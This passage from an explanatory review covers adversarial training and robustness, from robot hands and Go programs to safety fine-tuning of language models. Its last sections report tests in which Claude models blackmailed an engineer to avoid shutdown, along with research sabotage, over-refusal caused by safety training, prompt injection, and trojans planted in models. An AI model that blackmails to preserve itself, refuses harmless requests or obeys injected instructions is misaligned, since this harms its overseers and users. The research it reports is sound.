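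An adversary that is too strong can also stop an agent from learning. Pinto and colleagues found that very large forces made training unstable. In the extreme case, the agent can never complete the task, so it earns no reward to learn from. Schott and colleagues describe an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. It can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance makes crossing the bridge virtually impossible. If another route is only slightly worse, the agent should learn to take it. If the bridge is the only route, the disturbance has to be weaker there.

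Their method adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation. At each state, the attack must leave the agent able to earn at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{ordinary}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

where $Q_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the best return available without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best available under the strongest permitted attack, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If those returns are 100 and 20, and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the agent must still be able to earn 44. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of $\alpha$ produced agents that withstood a wide range of attack strengths and kept their ordinary performance. These agents did better than agents trained at one fixed strength or at randomly chosen strengths.

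In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose motor commands an adversary can alter by a limited amount. They gave ordinary performance a weight of $\omega$ and worst-case performance a weight of $1-\omega$. With this weighting, and calm weather as the ordinary condition, the delivery robot would take route A only if $\omega$ were above 0.75. When the updates for the two aims conflict during training, the method removes the part of each that works against the other. They report that the method made agents more resistant to several kinds of altered command while maintaining ordinary performance.

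Researchers have to find the best width for the set by experiment. In Herremans and colleagues' tests on Hopper with a changed torso mass, the agent did well when the planner could shift predicted states by 0.045 to 0.075, but performance declined at 0.12. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern, in that training against moderately strong attacks carried over most.

### A robot hand trained on ever wider variation

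Researchers who use domain randomisation also have to choose how widely to vary the simulator. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI automated this choice when they trained a humanoid robot hand entirely in simulation. They call their method automatic domain randomisation.

Training starts in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. Every property that can vary, such as friction or the size of the cube, has a range that starts as a single value. The algorithm picks a property, sets it to one end of its range, draws the others at random from their ranges and tests the policy. After enough tests, it averages the results and moves that end of the range outwards by a fixed step if the policy did well, or inwards if it did badly.

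Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of the variation as

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of properties and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the two ends of the range for property $i$. Doubling every range raises this measure by 0.69. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

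They first tested the method on an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. The table shows the average number of successes before the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

| How the trainers set the ranges | Breadth | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
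| By hand | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatically, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, extra large | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatically, largest | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The most informative comparison is between the policy trained on the hand-set ranges and the one trained on the large automatic ranges, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. The hand-set policy had two more successes in the simulation test, which used the ranges it had trained on. But it had more than ten fewer on the real hand, which differed from the simulator in ways that nobody could fully specify. Training on the narrower ranges therefore helped slightly in the conditions they covered, at the expense of much worse performance outside them. Both policies had trained on varied physics, however,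 so this doesn't show that narrow variation is worse than none. The last two policies also had much more training, so their better results cannot be credited to breadth alone.

The hand's vision system, a separate network that estimated the Rubik's cube's position and orientation from camera images, does have a baseline trained without randomised images. That baseline's average orientation error was 4.0 degrees in simulation but 128.8 degrees on real images. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images. Randomisation made orientation estimates slightly worse in simulation, but without it the network failed on real images.

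A policy can also become outdated when the hardware it controls changes. Akkaya and colleagues retested the policy from their group's earlier block-turning work after modifying the robot hand, and its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. The group had manually tuned its simulator and ranges to suit the earlier hardware.

### The cube, the glove and the giraffe

For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software chose the moves and the hand had to carry them out. A full scramble took 43 successful moves, each a rotation of one face or a flip of the whole cube. The best policy averaged 26.8 moves over ten trials, getting at least halfway in six and completing the sequence in two. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the hand relied on cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished.

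Broad variation also required an enormous amount of training. After two weeks with equal computing power, the policy with automatically set ranges averaged 3.8 moves, while the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8. The best policy trained for months at a larger scale, while the team also improved the simulator and changed the network. Training on the cube used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience over that period.

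Akkaya and colleagues then tried several disturbances absent from training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, which changed its friction and shape, and tied some of its fingers together. They covered the hand and cube with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several rotations and flips in every case.

These demonstrations suggest that protection carried over to some very different disturbances. But the researchers didn't measure success rates with and without the disturbances, so the glove might have halved the hand's success rate. They also didn't test a policy trained with less variation under the same disturbances. The demonstrations are therefore evidence that the policy did not collapse, but not that broad training made it better than a baseline.

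### Policies that infer their conditions

Broad variation might help by teaching a policy movements that work tolerably under all conditions, or by teaching it to identify the conditions it faces and adjust. The hand's policy can identify conditions and adjust because it includes an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. This memory changes during use even though the network's weights stay fixed.

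Akkaya and colleagues looked for such adjustment in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. The first flip took longest, and the average time later settled at about four seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. When they erased the memory partway through, the next flips were slower, and then the hand sped up again. They also trained a small network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were near chance at the start of a trial and later became more than 80% accurate. Predictions of the cube's mass, which probably matters less to the task, reached only 50 to 60% accuracy.

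The policy also adjusted to damage. When the researchers disabled a random joint in the hand during a trial, the policy failed much more often, then gradually improved. It never performed as well as a policy whose joint had been broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy's memory may have become fixed on information about the undamaged hand, though the other policy also had more time to learn about the damage. On the real hand, they noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling with one rotation for a while, perhaps because it had "forgotten" how the cube behaves in a flip. If so, the policy resembles the evolving forests, which lost their firebreaks where no spark had landed recently.

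In the route example, suppose the delivery robot can read a wind gauge for 1 unit of energy, then take A in calm weather and B in wind. It uses 11 units on calm days and 16 on windy ones, or 11.5 on average. That average is lower than for either fixed choice, and the worst case is almost as good as B's. But the gauge doesn't detect floods. If A floods, the robot still takes it on every calm day, which is nine days in ten, and uses the full extra energy each time. Adaptation helps with a novel disturbance only if the disturbance produces signs the agent has learned to interpret and requires a response the agent already knows.

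In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for a four-legged robot. One part of the training teaches the policy to adapt to the kinds of physics it trained on, and another aims to keep it robust when the physics is unlike anything in training. A module inside the policy identifies and responds to both situations. They report strong performance in both, in simulation and on a real robot. Similarly, the delivery robot would notice that conditions matched neither calm weather nor wind, and fall back on a cautious plan.

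### Robots and cooks under newer tests

Researchers often test robust agents on tasks they designed for their own method, which makes the results hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a shared collection of more than 60 tasks, most of them involving simulated robots. A tester can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

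The collection separates disturbances present in both training and testing from those that appear only in testing. Gu and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, to control HalfCheetah, and added random noise to its observations or actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the noise appeared only in testing. Training with noise therefore helped against the same noise, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would help or hurt under a different disturbance.

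In the main experiments on algorithms designed for robustness, the disturbance was present during both training and testing. One such algorithm, OMPO, controlled a four-legged robot under changing gravity and wind, and a Hopper whose torso and foot changed length. It did significantly worse than under constant conditions. In another test, a robot arm opened a door while the door's distance and the height of its handle changed together. An algorithm called RSC, which generates extra varied data during training, kept its rewards steadier than two others did. These experiments measured how hard the expected disturbances are. They did not compare agents trained to withstand one disturbance with agents that lacked that training under the other disturbances, although the collection has the tools to do so.

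Gu and colleagues also tested a less predictable adversary. They described the task to a language model, gave it the robot's current state and reward, and let it choose the false state the robot would observe. With the four-legged robot, this harmed performance more than random noise within the same limits. In another experiment, an algorithm designed to respect safety limits did better with disturbances than without them. As with RARL, a suitable amount of difficulty during training seems able to improve an agent in general.

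Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, found that adding a few objects before a game began could significantly reduce the rewards of two common kinds of agent. The agents played Overcooked, a game in which two characters cook and serve soup. Every standard game starts with empty counters. Wang and Liu placed a few onions or dishes on the counters, or onions in an empty pot. These objects did little to obstruct the cooks, who could have put them there themselves in an ordinary game. Wang and Liu searched for damaging arrangements and deliberately excluded those that the agents had often encountered.

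Those agents had not been trained to withstand disturbances, so their failures can't show whether such training makes agents more fragile. Wang and Liu conclude that existing methods of robust training may not suit rearranged kitchens, because they were designed for other disturbances, such as small changes to observations. That would mean the protection doesn't carry over, but not that the training does net harm. Ordinary adversarial training is also difficult here, because an agent that can't function in the rearranged kitchen may earn no reward to learn from. Wang and Liu therefore first trained the agent to behave in altered kitchens much as it did in the standard one, then used reinforcement learning in both. They report that this made the agents far more robust to rearranged objects and could even improve their play in the standard kitchen.

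## Go programs trained against known winning strategies

In a two-player game, the opponent is the disturbance an agent has to withstand. Developers often train agents for such games through *self-play*, in which the agent plays against current or past copies of itself. When it discovers a winning strategy, its copies soon use that strategy too, so it has to learn a counter. Self-play is therefore a form of adversarial training, and idealised versions provably reach a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit the agent. In practice, the agent trains only against opponents that play much as it does.

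An *adversarial policy* is a strategy trained to beat one particular agent, called the victim. The attacker freezes the victim, so that it stops learning, and plays against it many times. Suppose the attacker takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the victim's policy $\pi_v$ takes action $b$ with probability $\pi_v(b\mid s)$. If $T$ describes the rules of the game, the attacker's chance of reaching state $s'$ is

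$$T_{\text{attack}}(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

Because the victim no longer learns, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a winning strategy. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, both agents keep learning.

An agent's *exploitability* is how much better an opponent can do against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for a game as large as Go. A successful adversarial policy proves that an agent is at least somewhat exploitable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the agent is secure.

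### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to attack simulated robots that another group had trained by self-play. The games were penalty kicks, sumo wrestling, and one in which a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The adversaries trained for less than 3% as many steps as their victims had.

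The adversarial blocker never stood up but collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, although it did worse against the normal one. The adversarial blocker was therefore winning by affecting what the runner observed.

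Unfamiliarity alone did not explain the failure. Opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games against the runner and the wrestlers, though they won 30 to 50% of the penalty contests. The adversarial sumo wrestler couldn't fall over, because that loses the match, so it knelt in the middle of the ring. One of its three victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the other two coped better.

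Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner. Training against the adversary alone cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner trained against a random mixture of the two opponents learned the same defence and lost less of that skill. The normal blocker still beat it in 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before retraining.

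New adversaries trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the first adversary had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. These adversaries also beat the original runner, so retraining had not created the weakness to tripping, though it did harm the runner's ordinary play. Retraining made the runner harder to confuse but gave it little protection against physical contact.

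### Rings of stones that a superhuman program misjudges

The simulated robots were poor athletes by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches possible continuations, and it generally plays better when the search is longer, as measured in *visits*.

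The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The same adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo remained about as strong as before.

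A new adversary, trained against the patched program, discovered the *cyclic attack*. The adversary lures KataGo into building a group that forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside, as an amateur would. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole ring.

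When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, this adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the unpatched one. The similar win rates show that the patch neither created the cyclic weakness nor gave much protection against it.

KataGo lost less often with more search, but it still lost 72% of games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Yet the adversary was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The adversary also won a few games against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without training against either.

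### Training on known positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack in progress. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent as players found more such positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. After further training against the hardened versions, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

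*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on later versions that had received more than twice as much of this training. The original adversary no longer won any games, but after further training it won 92% of them with a slight variant of the old strategy.

The adversaries won less often when KataGo searched more. One retrained adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this adversary's games to the training data. The adversary then won 3% of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which used a larger, more elongated ring. It beat the May 2024 version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

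These figures may not mean that the additional hardening made KataGo easier to beat, because the newer adversary also did better than the earlier one against the December version, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The newer adversary needed less further training, 293 GPU-days compared with 1,098 for the earlier one (a GPU-day is a day of computing on one graphics processor). Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversary was slow because of its training schedule and because it happened to settle on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve.

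The original adversary won with varied shapes inside the ring, whereas the one trained against the December version of KataGo almost always built the same shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses to exploit.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had trained it on only a small number of known positions, mainly to preserve its ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues next tried a more intensive approach, *iterated adversarial training*. In each of nine rounds, the defender first trained on a mix of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the updated defender.

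By the end of each defensive step, the defender was winning more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it generally beat the earlier adversaries too. But after the adversary trained against the final defender, it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversary's total training used 26% as much computing as the defender's, if the computing used to train the earlier adversaries is counted as part of the defence.

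Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries separately, without access to the intermediate defenders. At 512 visits, one won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's computing, and the other won 91%. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%. As with catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers, it was hard to tell from the defender's success against its training opponent that it would fail against a new one.

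All these adversaries used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who could counter one version could almost certainly counter them all, but the defender had learned to handle particular versions without fully learning how to counter cyclic attacks in general.

Matches between adversaries and defenders from different rounds help show whether training created new weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues report that an adversary able to beat one defender could also beat every earlier one. The earlier versions include KataGo before any hardening, so these weaknesses were probably already there.

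The training also gave some protection against an adversary trained against KataGo's December 2023 version, which had played no part in the nine rounds. The defenders got better at resisting this adversary until the fourth round and then stopped improving. It won only 5% of games against the final defender.

One result, however, could mean that hardening made the program easier to attack at low search. At 256 visits, the first of the separately trained adversaries learned to beat the final defender sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program. But the two training times are not directly comparable, because the newer adversary trained with different settings, including a larger share of games on full-sized boards.

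Hardening made the program weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games, although the defender was still clearly superhuman.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs with the cyclic weakness appear to use convolutional networks. KataGo's developer suggested that these networks use a local calculation to determine whether a group is safe, and that this calculation fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

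The new program reached roughly the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore does not depend on convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an agent that always plays an equally strong opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to explore positions that would expose them. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

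The transformer and a small convolutional network trained for comparison both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as training made them stronger players. If self-play counts as hardening against skilled opponents, this appears to fit the engineers' thesis that protecting agents better against expected opponents makes them more fragile to an unexpected one.

However, the original adversary had learned to beat strong programs, and weaker ones may not build the rings it needs. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later versions, while the finished adversary did poorly against the early one. They concluded that different versions have different weaknesses. So if a program becomes more vulnerable to one adversary, that doesn't show it has become more exploitable overall.

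### The gift attack and the undefended program

The weakness most likely to have been created by hardening is the *gift attack*, which Tseng and colleagues discovered in the December 2023 version of KataGo and which doesn't involve a ring. KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid it because the capture would recreate an earlier position. As a result, one of the adversary's groups that had seemed lost survives, which is disastrous for KataGo.

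The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The adversary used 6% as much training compute as KataGo and won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits. Its win rate dropped sharply once KataGo searched beyond about 1,024 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also tested the gift adversary against the undefended KataGo from 2022, and the adversary won no games, even when KataGo used only four visits. The hardened program lost 91% of its games to the same adversary, so by the strict definition, hardening did net harm against this opponent.

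But the comparison is biased against the hardened program. The adversary had trained to steer that program's network into the losing position, and another network may make different moves along the way. The transformer program, which had not been hardened, didn't lose to it either. An adversary trained against one program will tend to do worse against others, regardless of which are hardened.

The two versions of KataGo also differ in network design, and the December 2023 version had received about one and a half times as much training. Cyclic positions made up only a tiny part of that training, so the result can't be confidently attributed to them.

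After learning of the attack, KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged positions from the gift adversary's games. He thought it more likely that the adversary was specialised than that the weakness was new. This suggests that at least part of the weakness existed before KataGo was trained on cyclic positions, but Tseng and colleagues do not say whether the older networks predate that training. A network that misjudges a position also would not necessarily be led into it during a game.

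A fair test would train two networks of the same design for the same time, one with cyclic positions and one without, then train a new gift adversary against each. Without this test, we can't conclude that training on cyclic positions created the weakness to the gift attack. After KataGo's developer added gift positions to its training, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

### Comparing each program with its own adversaries

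Adversaries specialise, so a fairer comparison tests each program against the most successful adversaries trained to beat it. The table gives these adversaries' win rates, in per cent, at different levels of search by the victim. Dashes mark levels with no directly comparable figure.

| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | – | 97 | – |
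| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91 | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | – | 75 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final cyclic | – | 59 | 42 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 81 | 4 | – |
| Transformer program | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78 |

At 4,096 visits, every hardened version of KataGo did better against its own adversaries than the undefended version. The difference was probably larger with more search, since the undefended program lost 82% of games at a million visits, while the final defender from the nine rounds lost 42% at 65,536. These results fit narrow carry-over, since training removed the known attack and partly protected against related ones but left variants that a determined attacker could find.

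The table does not entirely rule out net harm. The undefended program already lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits, so a hardened program could do only slightly worse. A better adversary might also exist for any of these programs. With more search, the hardened programs could have done worse by a larger margin, but they still did better than the undefended one.

### Finding more varied attacks

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known adversary took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defenders. They suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, which would require ways to generate varied attacks with less compute. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that maintain a population of different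 strategies.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less computation because it searches directly for varied situations in which an agent performs badly, without training an opponent. It works with different kinds of agent, whereas the attacks on KataGo rely on its network and on computationally intensive tree search. Training on varied failures could be useful, since the adversaries in the nine rounds kept returning to rings.

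No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained new adversaries against KataGo's current networks. The latest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, the month KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. No one has tested whether those networks have learned to recognise rings in general or only more variants of them.

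## Language-model agents trained against known failures

KataGo's developers learned of its weaknesses because it lost games. A language-model agent's weaknesses can be harder to notice, since the agent may behave well in every test and badly elsewhere.

A *language model* is a neural network trained to continue text, and an agent built on one can also act, for example by sending emails or running programs. To make an agent safer, developers list the behaviours they want to prevent, such as lying under pressure. They collect situations in which the model misbehaves, write or generate a better response to each, and train the model further on those responses (*fine-tuning*). Then they test it on situations that were not in the training data.

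The listed behaviours are the perturbation set, and the model before this fine-tuning is the baseline.

### Ten listed failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, handed this process over to AI agents. They chose ten failures, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and built on one another's findings to improve its results on three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

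$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{score before}}$$

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to the maximum score of 1. The agents maximised the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, which falls to zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve.

The protection carried over to new situations. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison under Petri, an audit in which another language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test.

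However, Chen and colleagues deliberately used only held-out benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. They point out that a model can lie because someone pressures it or because someone instructs it to, and that fixing one problem may not fix the other. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its newer title describes the evidence better because it limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

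Even this carry-over depended on training against several benchmarks at once. In one run, the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark. On a third, the model did worse than before training (−11.9%), though this result comes from a single method.

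Chen and colleagues repeated the test with three teams, each working on a different benchmark for refusing harmful requests. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three training benchmarks. On benchmarks not used in its training, each team's winning method raised some scores and lowered others, and the average barely changed. Similarly, image classifiers trained with varied augmentation generalized better than those trained with a single kind of noise.

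### Side effects outside the list

Training against one failure can worsen another without affecting the score. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two larger experiments, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, in which an audit scored ten failures together. Of the trained versions, 116 of 340 improved on all ten failures for the smaller model, as did 141 of 227 for the larger one. Help with harmful tasks worsened most often, but the change was rarely large enough to distinguish from noise. Training can thus reduce ten listed failures together, but these results don't establish how it affects failures outside the list.

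One large side effect was over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. The highest-scoring version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.0 on the combined safety measure, compared with 21.6 for the best version that passed all the checks. But its over-refusal averaged 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.01 for the untrained model. Of the 73 versions that the checks rejected, 69 failed on over-refusal. The training therefore did net harm to a behaviour outside the ten that the agents were trying to improve. Chen and colleagues caught this because they had expected and measured it.

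Training may also have weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. The chosen model scored lower on a test of this ability in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. Each drop was within the measurement error, and the test could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten experiments, although some experiments shared a starting model.

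### Training on near-copies of the test

In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and compared several remedies in *Teaching Claude Why*.

They considered whether the earlier training had caused the problem, and concluded that it had mostly just failed to prevent it. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools and could not act by itself. It protected the model in conversation but not enough when the model worked as an agent. In later experiments, reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour even in a model without any of the new remedies, which would be surprising if that training were the source of the failure. The safety training seems to have focused on the situations where trouble was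 expected.

The most direct remedy was to train the model on thousands of invented dilemmas resembling the tests, paired with responses in which it declined to misbehave. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Tokens, millions | Misbehaviour, % |
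|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, model also reasons about its values | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1 |

Training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvement did not carry over to a broader automated audit. Such training also makes the tests less useful, because a low rate of blackmail no longer indicates that the model behaves well in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

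Training on advice to users carried over better. In this data the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so it differs greatly from a test in which the model itself must act. The model trained on it did best in the broader audit, despite far less data. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour in the tests was 19%, barely lower than with no further training.

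Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches the reasons for good behaviour, and other results fit that explanation. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate study, Anthropic taught models different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, then gave them identical examples of those preferences. The models generalised differently to subjects such as art and transport, each in line with the reasons it had learned. Two models can therefore pass the same test of listed behaviour and still behave differently in situations it doesn't cover.

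Making the conversational training more varied, by adding tool descriptions and more complex instructions, also made misbehaviour in the agent tests fall faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task. All these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues caution that other developers may get different ones.

### Good behaviour in the wrong place

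*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the clearest net harm. Several models were fine-tuned on examples of behaviour that was appropriate in one context, then tested in another where the same behaviour was inappropriate. The table gives the range of misbehaviour rates across the models, in per cent.

| Subject of the test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
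|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4 | 29.2–51.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4 | 11.9–31.2 |

In a third subject, physical safety, misbehaviour also rose, although some models already had high rates and rose by at most 6.3 percentage points.

None of the training examples showed bad behaviour, so a developer checking them all would have found nothing to remove. For example, a model that learns to pass a patient's records to the treating doctor might also pass them to an employer. The harm depends on how the two contexts are related, as it did for the delivery robot whose sheltered route was more likely to flood. The researchers chose contexts that call for opposite behaviour, so the figures show how large the harm can be, not how common it is in ordinary safety training.

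### Disturbing the model from within

Developers can train only on failures they can find. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to reach failures without knowing which inputs would cause them. Their method disturbs a network's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. If $f$ is the part of the network before the chosen layer and $g$ the part after it, training solves

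$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Ordinary adversarial training adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the input $x_i$. Casper and colleagues instead perturbed the model's activations. They reasoned that activations represent more abstract concepts than pixels or words do, so a small change to them might trigger a failure that would otherwise require a very particular input.

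The researchers first planted eight *trojans*, unwanted responses to specific triggers, in each model. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data while disturbing the activations, disturbing the inputs or adding random internal noise. For the language models, disturbing the inputs meant changing the numerical representation of each word, because words themselves can't change by tiny amounts.

Casper and colleagues tested the image classifier on 18 attacks absent from training, taken from the later version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. In most runs of ordinary adversarial training, most of the saved versions were less robust to the new attacks than the network had been before the run. Kang and colleagues had found that robustness from ordinary adversarial training could carry over to other attacks. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, since some of their own runs also improved robustness.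 They fine-tuned an already trained network for a single pass through the data, which may explain why their results were worse.

Disturbing the activations gave a better balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness to the new attacks than ordinary adversarial training did. By Casper and colleagues' measure, the improvement was 68% greater, but the advantage was only about 1% in a model that detected descriptions of injuries in text.

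In Llama-2-7b-chat, disturbing the activations removed trojans better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on the other. Under some settings, all three methods made the model more likely to produce a trojan's planted response to its trigger. This is net harm, but the adversary may not be responsible, since random noise could also cause it.

These models were small by current standards, and none acted as an agent. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes how later researchers have aimed the internal disturbances at particular harmful behaviours. That version again starts from a failure someone has listed.

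### Failures tied to a trigger

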